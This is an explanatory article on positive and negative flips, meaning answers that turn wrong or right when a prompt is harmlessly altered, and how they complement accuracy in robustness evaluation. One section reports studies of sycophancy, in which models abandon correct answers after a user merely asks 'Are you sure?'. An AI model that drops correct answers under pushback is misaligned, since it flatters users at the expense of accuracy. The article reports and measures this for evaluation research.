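# Positive and negative flips as a measure of prompt robustness in language models

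## What are positive and negative flips?

Positive and negative flips are changes in whether a language model gets a question right after someone alters the prompt (the text the model receives) in a way that should make no difference. A negative flip is a right answer that turns wrong, and a positive flip is a wrong answer that turns right. In one negative flip, a language model correctly picked a brick wall from a list of options for the school science question "Which of these objects is opaque?" When the question contained a doubled space and the options were unchanged, the model picked stained glass windows.

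*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper about a software tool for making such edits, lists this case with eleven others. Typing "off" for "of" in a question about which option is not a form of precipitation changed an answer from wind to snow. Stretching a few letters ("Which isss aaaa renewable resource?") changed another from trees to aluminum. Tran chose the twelve as illustrations, and all of them go from right to wrong, so they don't show how often such failures happen or which direction is more common. Across 1,172 questions, swapping in confusable words like "off" lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on average, but changed around fifty answers on each model. The edit made some right answers wrong and happened to correct others, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that it does almost nothing.

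### How a test produces a flip

Tests like this start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers (the answers its makers regard as right). A question and its reference answer make up an item. It remains the same item if the question is reworded or the text around it changes. Accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly.

A perturbation is a change to the prompt that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as a typo, a paraphrase or a stretch of irrelevant text. The model's result on the unperturbed prompt is the baseline. An edit that looks harmless to its designer may still change the meaning of the question, in which case a changed answer may be correct. Tran used a second language model to check whether original and edited texts meant the same thing. The model classified the meaning as unchanged for 100% of layout changes, but for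 only 74% of word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. The check used only six source texts, so these percentages are rough.

A grader then decides whether the model's answer matches the reference. In Tran's test, software computed the probability the model assigned to each option, adjusted for length, and took the highest as the answer, so the model didn't write anything. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, had models work through arithmetic problems and put the final answer after a fixed marker. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used another language model to judge free-form responses. Any of these methods can go wrong. If a perturbation leads the model to phrase a correct answer in a form that the grader marks as wrong, the results will include a negative flip that never happened.

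At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time, and an item either flips or doesn't. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn. Under sampling, each item has a correctness probability, which is the chance that the model answers it correctly on one run. Zhang and colleagues estimated this by running each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with irrelevant text before it.

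Greedy decoding records only the model's top choice, so when two options are nearly tied, a perturbation that barely changes their probabilities can flip the answer. Sampling would show how small that change is, but two sampled runs of the same prompt can disagree even without a perturbation.

### The four outcomes

Comparing one run at baseline with one run under the perturbation puts each item in exactly one of four cells:

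| | Right under the perturbation | Wrong under the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at baseline** | Right both times | Negative flip |
| **Wrong at baseline** | Positive flip | Wrong both times |

The flip rate is the total number of positive and negative flips divided by the number of items. The net change in accuracy is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of items. Because positive and negative flips cancel in the net change, many items can flip while accuracy barely changes.

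*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports flips in both directions. The study tested a one-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, under the original scoring and under ParaEval, a method meant to make results depend less on exact phrasing. In English, 149 answers went from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points. In Spanish, 124 went from right to wrong and 126 from wrong to right, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 points even though 250 answers had changed.

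A model that picks wrong option B at baseline and wrong option C under the perturbation has changed its answer, but the change is neither a positive nor a negative flip because both answers are wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, leave these wrong-to-wrong changes out of their flip counts for two reasons. When models write free text, two wrong answers rarely match word for word, so nearly every repeated failure would register as a change. On multiple-choice questions, users may not much care which wrong answer they get. Including these changes would have raised the flip counts by 19% on one multiple-choice benchmark and 43% on another.

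### Where the terms come from

The idea predates current language models and first compared two versions of a model on the same input. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied classifiers that a company repeatedly retrains and relaunches. They called the share of examples on which two versions disagree "churn", with changes for the better called "wins" and changes for the worse "losses". *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) traces churn to a 2004 paper by Madani and colleagues, which called it "disagreement".

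In their example, the old classifier is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. In the best case, the new one keeps every right answer and fixes 1% of the examples, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, it loses 9% and gains 10%, so churn is 19%. Accuracy improves by the same amount in both cases, but in the worst case users and downstream software have to cope with nineteen times as many changes, and the company has to label almost 1,000 of the disagreements, rather than 10, before it can be confident that the new version is better. Churn can be measured without reference answers, because finding a disagreement requires only the two predictions, but it doesn't separate wins from losses.

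Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called the two directions "positive flip" and "negative flip". They were writing about image classifiers, and their motivating example was photo software whose new version mislabels old photos that the previous version labeled correctly. Software engineers call this a regression. Yan and colleagues measured it by the negative flip rate, the share of all samples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

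Negative flips can occur even when accuracy stays the same. Two ResNet-152 networks, trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting values, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If all of those differences are between right and wrong labels, replacing one network with the other breaks 5.2% of the answers and fixes another 5.2%, because their accuracy is equal. If some are between two wrong labels, there are fewer flips. Negative flips also occur when the new model is more accurate. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with a ResNet-152 cut the error rate substantially but still produced negative flips on 3% of the images.

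Meanwhile, other researchers held the model fixed and changed the input. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. One of its test types, the invariance test, checks whether a prediction stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter. For instance, they changed place names in tweets addressed to airlines, which should not affect whether software classifies a tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 20.8% of these cases, and on 10.2% of cases where two neighboring letters were swapped. Like churn, an invariance test needs no reference answers, so a failure may mean that a right answer became wrong, a wrong answer became right, or one wrong answer replaced another.

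Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) soon combined the two lines of research in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, which shares two authors with Yan's paper. They measured negative flips in language models across updates and used CheckList tests to see which linguistic phenomena the regressions affected. But they were still comparing an old model with a new one.

Dutta and colleagues extended the study of flips in both directions to large language models, again comparing two models on the same input. They studied compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy usually changed by less than 2 points, while flips reached 13.6%. They were puzzled that gains and losses nearly balanced. Losses might be expected to far outnumber gains, because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer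 that changes has only about a one in three chance of becoming right.

They found that wrong answers change much more easily than right ones. The gap in probability between the model's first and second choices tends to be smaller when the first choice is wrong, so a little noise is more likely to swap the two. In one compressed 70-billion-parameter model, 5.0% of the originally right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the originally wrong ones. This explains how random noise can correct answers without adding any knowledge. The evidence is about noise inside the model, though, and rewording a prompt may not have the same effect.

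Research on model updates still uses the terms in Yan's sense. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, compared ways of teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions. One method lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 points, with 62 right answers lost and 41 wrong ones corrected.

### From two models to two prompts

In prompt studies, the model stays fixed and the input varies. The same four cells apply, but their meaning changes. Model updates are meant to correct old mistakes, so a positive flip after an update is an intended result. When a doubled space corrects a mistake, the model hasn't improved, because the space carries no information about the answer and the next stray keystroke may bring the mistake back. A positive flip under a harmless perturbation is therefore evidence of the same instability as a negative one, even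 though it raises the score. Zhang and colleagues accordingly define instability so that gains and losses on individual questions add up instead of canceling.

The labels are also more arbitrary for prompts than for model versions, because two reasonable wordings of a question have no natural order like old and new. Swapping which wording is the baseline would turn every negative flip into a positive flip and vice versa. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* attributes the sign of the net change in its tests to how well the original phrasing happened to match the model's training text. If that is right, an excess of negative flips may partly reflect a benchmark whose published wording suits the model unusually well.

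### Other meanings of "flip"

For prompt robustness, the relevant flip is a change in correctness, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, after an edit that doesn't change the correct answer. Many papers use "flip" for something else, so two figures called "flip rate" may measure very different things.

Some studies make edits that change the right answer, so the model's answer should flip. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) paired images with captions that made the combination harmful, then replaced each caption with a benign one. An ideal model would change its verdict on every pair, for a flip rate of 100%. Because a model can also change its verdict in the wrong direction, they also report a "correct flip rate", which counts only pairs where both verdicts are right.

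In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) put wanted and unwanted flips on one scale. They graded edits from 0 (no effect on the reasoning) to 3 (clearly shifts support to another option) and computed a flip rate for each grade. A good model has a low flip rate at grade 0 and a high one at grade 3. They also regraded the edits in an earlier dataset, which altered single steps of a model's written reasoning and were expected to change its answer. More than half of those edits turned out to be weak, so keeping the same answer after one of them was not an error.

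Another common usage counts any change of answer as a flip, whether or not either answer is correct. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, records a flip when at least one paraphrase of a yes-or-no question changes the model's answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) computes a flip rate for reordered answer options, also without reference answers. When only two answers are possible, every change is between right and wrong, so this usage and the stricter one count the same events for any single pair of prompts. With four options, this usage also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Because *PSF-Med* records a flip if at least one paraphrase changes the answer, testing more paraphrases can raise its flip rate but never lower it.

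Han and colleagues count only negative flips, which are answers that turn from right to wrong. They swapped names in arithmetic problems and rewrote "$5" as "5 dollars", and report flip rates between 28.8% and 45.1% for three models. These rates leave out wrong answers that the same edits corrected, so we can't tell from them how many answers changed in total or how accuracy changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), by contrast, reports a separate rate for each direction under paraphrase.

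A model may also change its answer after a user objects. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) studied this with the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a question, a simulated user replies with something like "Are you sure?", and the model confirms or changes its answer. Ten models of that time changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The experiment mostly tests sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The second prompt adds the model's earlier answer and a hint that it may be wrong, so it isn't a harmless rewording of the first.

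Terms also vary within this line of work. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) uses "flip rate" only for right answers abandoned under pressure and calls the rate of change from wrong to right the "recovery rate". Under the same pressure, its two models abandoned a little over 40% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes changes by what the user supplies. It treats abandoning a right answer after pushback without a reason as a failure, and correcting a wrong answer after relevant evidence as what a good model should do. A prompt change such as a typo or a doubled space provides no such evidence.

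## What do flip counts show that accuracy does not?

Comparing two accuracies gives only the balance of gains and losses, while flip counts give the gains and losses themselves. Two identities connect them. Let N be the negative flip rate and P the positive flip rate, each as a share of all items. Subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels every item with the same result both times, so:

net change = P − N

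The flip rate adds the two instead:

flip rate = P + N

Readers can calculate the rates of positive flips (P) and negative flips (N) from the two accuracies and the overall flip rate. P is half of (flip rate + net change in accuracy), and N is half of (flip rate − net change in accuracy). If a paper reports only the accuracies, readers can calculate the difference between P and N, but not P or N itself.

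### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly at baseline. A perturbation makes 60 of those answers wrong and corrects 50 of the 200 that were wrong.

| | Right under the perturbation | Wrong under the perturbation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at baseline** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Wrong at baseline** | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| **Total** | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Suppose a perturbation of the prompt breaks 60 of a model's answers on a 1,000-item test and corrects 50. Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, while the negative flip rate is 6%, the positive flip rate is 5%, and the total flip rate is 11%. A different perturbation that breaks 10 answers and corrects none also lowers accuracy from 80% to 79%, but its flip rate is only 1%. The flip counts show that the first perturbation changed the result on eleven times as many items, even though the drop in accuracy was the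 same.

Accuracies of 80% and 79% are compatible with flip rates from 1% to 41%. On a 1,000-item test, the score drops by 10 items, so at least 10 answers must change from right to wrong. Each further change from right to wrong needs a change from wrong to right to offset it, and each such pair adds two flips without changing the score. The model starts with only 200 wrong answers, so at most 200 can become right while 210 become wrong, for a total of 410 flips.

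*One Bias Score, Two Factors* derives the same upper limit for any number of conditions. An item can flip only if the model gets it wrong at least once, so there can't be more flipped items than wrong answers. With K conditions and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). Two conditions averaging 79.5% give a limit of 2 × 20.5%, or 41%. For two conditions, the lower limit is the difference between their accuracies.

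The range of possible flip rates narrows as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that scores 98% and then 97% can flip on at most 5% of items. The range is also narrow for very weak models, because every flip requires one of the two answers to be correct. A model that scores 5% and then 4% can flip on at most 9% of items. Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting stability at such low accuracy as robustness.

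When one model is much stronger than another, accuracy alone gives a good guess at which one flips more. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the flip rate under reordered options. The cap isn't the whole reason, since the relationship also holds where the cap doesn't rule out any flip rate.

Flip counts add more information when accuracies are close. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) scored many prompts for one medical task on one model, Llama 3 70B, and measured how often answers changed when each prompt was paraphrased. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some of the most accurate prompts were unstable.

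*One Bias Score, Two Factors* found a similar difference between two remedies for models that favor certain option letters. One remedy estimates the model's preference for each letter and divides it out. The other asks each question with the options in order and in reverse, then combines the probabilities. Both roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the correct option. But combining the two orders reduced the number of questions whose answers changed under reordering by about a third, while correcting for letter preference barely reduced it.

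### Which items to divide by

The 60 negative flips in the example are 6% of all items but 7.5% of the 800 the model answered correctly at baseline. The 50 positive flips are 5% of all items but 25% of the 200 it answered incorrectly.

Dividing flips by all items gives rates whose difference is the change in accuracy: a 5% positive flip rate minus a 6% negative flip rate is a one-point fall. Dividing by only the items that could flip in a given direction gives the chance that a right answer becomes wrong or that a wrong one becomes right. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French prompts, uses the second method and reports the share of originally correct answers that became incorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also separates the items a model first answered correctly from those it first answered incorrectly.

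The second kind of rate can't be subtracted to find the change in accuracy. Here, 25% of wrong answers improved and only 7.5% of right answers broke, yet accuracy fell because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same two rates, a model with a baseline accuracy of 60% would lose 4.5 points and gain 10, so its score would rise by 5.5 points. The same degree of instability can therefore lower the score on an easy benchmark and raise it on a hard one.

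These rates also depend on which wording is the baseline. If we swap the two wordings in the example, 50 of 790 right answers become wrong (6.3%) and 60 of 210 wrong answers become right (28.6%), but the flip rate is still 11%.

Comparing negative flip rates between models raises another problem. Every negative flip is an error under the perturbation, so a model with few errors will have few negative flips however unstable it is. Yan and colleagues met this problem when comparing image classifiers and introduced the relative negative flip rate:

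relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate ÷ (baseline accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator is the negative flip rate expected if the new errors were independent of which items were right before. In the example, that is 0.80 × 0.21 = 0.168, or 168 items. Only 60 items went from right to wrong, so the relative rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.168, or about 0.36. For the 10/0 perturbation, it is about 0.06.

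Yan and colleagues used the relative negative flip rate to check whether a method reduced negative flips or just reduced errors. When they replaced single networks with groups of 16 and averaged each group's outputs, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 1.70% and the error rate fell from about 30% to 26%. The relative rate fell from 30.5% to 8.9%, so higher accuracy accounted for only a small part of the drop in negative flips.

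They don't define a matching figure for positive flips, but the same reasoning works. If results under the two wordings were independent, 0.20 × 0.79 of the items, or 158, would go from wrong to right. Only 50 did, about 0.32 of that number. This ratio is close to the 0.36 for negative flips, even though 25% of wrong answers became right and only 7.5% of right answers became wrong. Much of the gap between those percentages arises because the model is right most of the time, so a wrong answer that gets a fresh try has a good chance of becoming right.

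However, a relative rate of 0.36 doesn't show that a model is robust. Hard questions tend to be hard in any wording, so almost any perturbation will give a rate well below the 1 expected under independence.

### What a positive flip means

Not all researchers count positive flips, which are changes from a wrong answer to a right one, against a model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, a robustness benchmark for models that write code, count flips in both directions but describe positive flips only as "(arguably)" non-robust. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended the benchmark to three more programming languages and described positive flips as non-robust without that qualification.

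In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) give an example that shows why flips are worth counting. They gave Llama 2 13B a passage on calculus and asked, in lower case, whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The model answered yes, which is wrong. It answered no when the question began with a capital letter and had no question mark, yes when the question mark was restored, and no when the whole question was in capitals.

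Anyone who tested only the version without a question mark would record a higher score, but a user who includes the question mark will still get the wrong answer. Similarly, the model gets each of the 50 corrected answers in the worked example right in one wording and wrong in another, as it does with the 60 that broke.

Leaving out positive flips can also distort an average. The performance drop rate, a common measure, is the fraction of its baseline score that a model loses. It is undefined for an item that starts at zero and improves, so studies that average it over items skip those cases. In the worked example, skipping the 50 corrected items and averaging over the other 950 gives a drop of 6.3%, although accuracy fell by one percentage point.

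Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions that treats rises and falls alike. They average it once with its sign, so that gains and losses cancel, and once without. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B scored 37% with the original wording and 33% on average with perturbed wordings. On a scale where the largest possible change is 1, the signed average was −0.04 and the unsigned average was 0.15, so most of the gains and losses canceled out.

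There is good reason to weigh positive and negative flips differently. Someone who has tested a system and relies on its right answers loses something when one becomes wrong, but may gain nothing when an answer they had already discarded becomes right. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the drop on the worst-affected questions separately from overall instability.

A developer choosing between two fixed prompts can reasonably base the choice on the net change in correct answers, since the answers a new wording corrects will stay corrected as long as that wording stays in place. The developer should confirm the change on fresh questions, because a prompt picked for its score on one set of questions may have scored well partly by luck.

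The direction of a flip also matters when the edit clarifies an ambiguous question, because a corrected answer is then a real improvement. Rabbi and colleagues saw slight improvements on Java problems after some edits to task descriptions and function names, when they required only three of five edited versions to work. They took this as a hint that refining prompts could help. That may be right if the edits made the tasks clearer, but most were changes such as typos and different case, so instability is the more natural explanation.

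### The case for average accuracy

The best argument against counting flips is that most people want to know how often a model will be right, and average accuracy over many wordings measures this. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with well over a hundred paraphrased instructions for most tasks. They recommend that developers report a new model's average performance over such paraphrases. If a user's question and wording are random draws from those tested, the chance of a right answer equals this average. In the worked example, the average is 79.5% for both perturbations, so the flip rate adds no useful information for a person who asks one question once.

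Average accuracy across prompts is the right measure of expected performance, and it is much better than accuracy on a single prompt. In Mizrahi and colleagues' tests, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46. Dutta and colleagues similarly concede that accuracy alone might be enough to evaluate compressed models if the real task closely matches the benchmark.

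Mizrahi and colleagues suggest different measures for different uses. For an application with a fixed instruction, they suggest the accuracy of the best wording. For a platform that handles many tasks, they multiply the best accuracy by 1 minus the gap between best and average, which lowers the score of a model that does well only with certain wordings. This combined score is still calculated from accuracies, so both perturbations in the worked example get the same score, 0.80 × (1 − 0.005) = 0.796.

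Flips matter when someone depends on particular answers. Suppose a company checks the model's answers to the baseline prompt, lets it handle only the 800 items it got right, and gives the other 200 to staff. If someone then rewords the prompt, the 60/50 perturbation makes 60 of the 800 trusted answers wrong, and the 50 corrections don't help because staff already handle those items. The 10/0 perturbation makes only 10 trusted answers wrong.

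Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, call a model that repeats its mistakes "arguably preferable" to an equally accurate one whose mistakes vary. One reason to agree is that a tester can find a repeated mistake once and work around it, but may miss one that occurs only with some wordings of the prompt.

Research on model compression provides direct evidence that flips predict other problems. Dutta and colleagues tested compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models with many flips wrote significantly worse responses than the original models, despite similar benchmark accuracy. But compression changes the model itself, so this doesn't establish that a model whose answers flip between prompts will also write worse.

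### What flips miss, and how other measures compare

In the worked example, the model answered 150 items wrong both times. If it had switched from one wrong option to another on 60 of them, the flip rate would still be 11%, even though 17% of the answers had changed.

Measures that ignore reference answers also count these changes. Nalbandyan and colleagues use a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same item that agree. Ten prompts give 45 pairs per item. If nine prompts produce the same answer and one produces another, nine pairs disagree and the item's rate is 80%.

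Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define sensitivity, which uses entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. They put each item to a model under 30 rephrasings of the instructions and average the predicted probability p of each class. Sensitivity is then:

sensitivity = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln C

where C is the number of possible classes. It is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all classes. With four classes, a split of 27 to 3 between two answers gives about 0.23, and a split of 15 to 15 gives 0.5.

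They pair this with a measure they call consistency, which is different from the consistency rate in *SCORE*. It compares items in the same class and is high when rephrasing affects them alike. If a model is sensitive but consistent, the rephrasings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, and the prompt probably needs work. If it is sensitive and inconsistent, the problem may be the model itself.

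A model can give stable answers and still be inaccurate. On a three-way classification task, with one example per class in the prompt, Errica and colleagues measured almost the same sensitivity for Llama 3 (0.014) and Mixtral (0.017), but Llama 3 scored 0.936 on an accuracy-like measure and Mixtral scored 0.652. In *SCORE*, the smallest model, Qwen2 7B, had low accuracy but repeated its answers more reliably than any other model on two benchmarks when only the random seed changed. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, the remedy that reduced changes was combining two option orders, and it worked partly by making the model repeat the same wrong option. All of these measures, including the flip rate, should therefore be reported with accuracy.

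Other researchers compare the model's probabilities instead of its answers. Across compressed models, Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, correlated almost perfectly with flips (a rank correlation of 0.98 on one benchmark). However, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites later evidence that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree but not which of them is right.

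Worst-case scores are stricter. Code researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. Wang and colleagues' Robust Pass creates s perturbed versions of each prompt and counts an attempt only if it passes on all of them. With n attempts per version, r of which pass on every version, a problem's score is:

robust pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

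Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing k attempts that all fail on some version. With one greedy attempt per version, the score is the share of problems solved under every version. The score can't rise as s grows, so scores for different values of s aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues recommend s = 5.

The table below applies several of these measures to the worked example, assuming four options per item and no switches between wrong answers. The worst-case score counts the baseline as one of the two wordings.

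| Measure | Needs reference answers? | 60 broken, 50 corrected | 10 broken, 0 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Yes | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Mizrahi and colleagues' combined score | Yes | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Worst case (right in both wordings) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| Flip rate | Yes | 11% | 1% |
| Relative negative flip rate | Yes | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Consistency rate | No | 89% | 99% |
| Sensitivity | No | 0.055 | 0.005 |

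With two wordings, the worst-case score is half of (the sum of the two accuracies − the flip rate). With more wordings, this formula no longer works, and a worst-case score does not measure corrected answers. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also report Robust Relative, which counts a negative flip if any perturbed version breaks a right answer and a positive flip if any version corrects a wrong one. With one perturbed version and greedy decoding, Robust Relative equals the flip rate.

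In their results, CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model, solved 50 of 164 problems at baseline and 21 under every perturbed version of the task description. These figures show that at least 29 right answers became wrong, but not whether any wrong ones were corrected. Robust Relative, which counts flips in both directions, was 35.4%, or 58 problems. Since only 50 answers were right to begin with, at least eight of the 58 must have been positive flips.

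The two scores can also rank models in opposite orders. Between the 2-billion and 16-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, average Robust Pass rose from 17.4% to 21.7%, which suggests that the larger model is more robust. But Robust Relative, where higher is worse, also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit. The larger model may just have had more right answers to lose, because it solved more problems at baseline.

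## How many answers flip in current models?

Putting meaningless text in front of a question usually changes a recent model's overall accuracy by about two percentage points or less. But on a small share of questions, it greatly raises or lowers the chance of a right answer. Zhang and colleagues found this in eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by running every question many times with and without the extra text.

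### A test with meaningless text

Zhang and colleagues wanted text whose content could not mislead a model. They made pseudo-words such as "qzdk" and "wzkco" from three to eight random letters and discarded any that were too close to real English words. They used a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words to compose ten contexts, each 10,000 tokens long (about 21,000 characters). They placed the context before the question as a separate message.

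Zhang and colleagues drew their questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA Verified has questions with short factual answers. They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others.

Each model answered each question 20 times on its own and twice with each of the ten contexts, which also makes 20 runs. They turned reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting where a model didn't allow that. (More reasoning reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.)

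The 20 runs give an estimate of the correctness probability in each condition. Write s₀ for an item's correctness probability without any context and s₁ to s₁₀ for its correctness probabilities with each of the ten contexts. The change for that item is:

Δ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10 − s₀

Averaging Δ over all N items gives the net change in accuracy. Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its sign:

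instability = Σ |Δ| ÷ N

Worst-tail degradation looks only at the tenth of items that lost the most. If m is the number of items in that tenth, then:

worst-tail degradation = −(sum of Δ over the m items with the lowest Δ) ÷ m

Suppose a test has ten items. One item's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, another's rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other eight stay the same. The net change is zero, but instability is 0.12, or 12 points, and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

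Instability would equal the flip rate if there were only one context and the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. With sampling, it also counts partial changes, so the item that fell from 0.9 to 0.3 adds 0.6 of a flip. Instability can miss changes because Zhang and colleagues average the changes over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value. If five contexts raise an item from 0.5 to 1 and the other five lower it to 0, the changes cancel and the item adds nothing.

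### Gains and losses in eight models

The table gives the results for five of the models on three of the benchmarks, in percentages or percentage points. Chance variation between runs inflates both measures, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of it.

| Model | Benchmark | Baseline accuracy | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
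| | GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| | SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| | GPQA | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| | SimpleQA | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| | GPQA | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| | SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
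| | GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| | SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| | GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| | SimpleQA | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

Accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points in 27 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four benchmarks. Instability ranged from 0.8 to 13.6 points and worst-tail degradation from 3.3 to 53.2.

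A more accurate model can be less stable. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 scored a point higher than GPT-5.5 at baseline, but the pseudo-words cut its chance of a right answer by 26 points on its worst-hit tenth of questions, compared with 10 points for GPT-5.5.

Mistral-Large-3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are both unstable on GPQA, but Gemini has more gains than losses and the reverse is true of Mistral. Before the correction for chance, instability is the average gain plus the average loss, and net change is the gain minus the loss, so we can calculate gains and losses separately, as we did with flip rates. Gemini's raw instability of 16.4 points consists of about 12.5 points of gains and 4 of losses. Mistral's 13.9 points consist of about 5.5 of gains and 8.5 of losses. GPT-5.5 had about 5 points of gains and 4.5 of losses, and chance accounts for nearly half of that total.

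Gemini's gain of 8.5 points is strange because the pseudo-words contain no science. The model must already have been able to answer those questions but often failed when given them alone. Extra text doesn't help Gemini in general, since the same pseudo-words lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

Mistral's losses on GPQA were concentrated in a few questions. On the worst-hit tenth, which is 19 questions, its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 65 points before the correction. Those questions alone would have lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, but accuracy fell by 3.0 points because gains on other questions offset more than half of that loss.

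Across models, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Some concentration would appear even if the pseudo-words had no effect, because a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong doesn't vary between runs. Still, the pseudo-words barely affect most questions and change results a great deal on a few, rather than making models slightly worse at everything.

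One of the few answers that flipped was to a question about which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League. GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool when given the question alone, but answered Napoli in a response to the question with pseudo-words in front. Its answer to a question about the lowest price at which a manufacturer can sell a saw without a short-term loss changed from wrong to right. It wrongly included overhead costs when given the question alone, but correctly counted only direct costs when the pseudo-words were added.

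Different models change on different questions. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Random variation can't explain a correlation that low, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable when Zhang and colleagues compared one half of its runs with the other. Questions that break one model are therefore of little use for testing another.

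Results on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret because the models rarely got its questions right. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0, but its baseline accuracy was 3.8%, so very few of its answers could flip from right to wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 11.5% and still lost 18.8 points on its worst-hit tenth.

### The kind and amount of added text

Real prompts are more likely to contain old messages or web pages than pseudo-words, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with three other kinds of irrelevant text: random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark.

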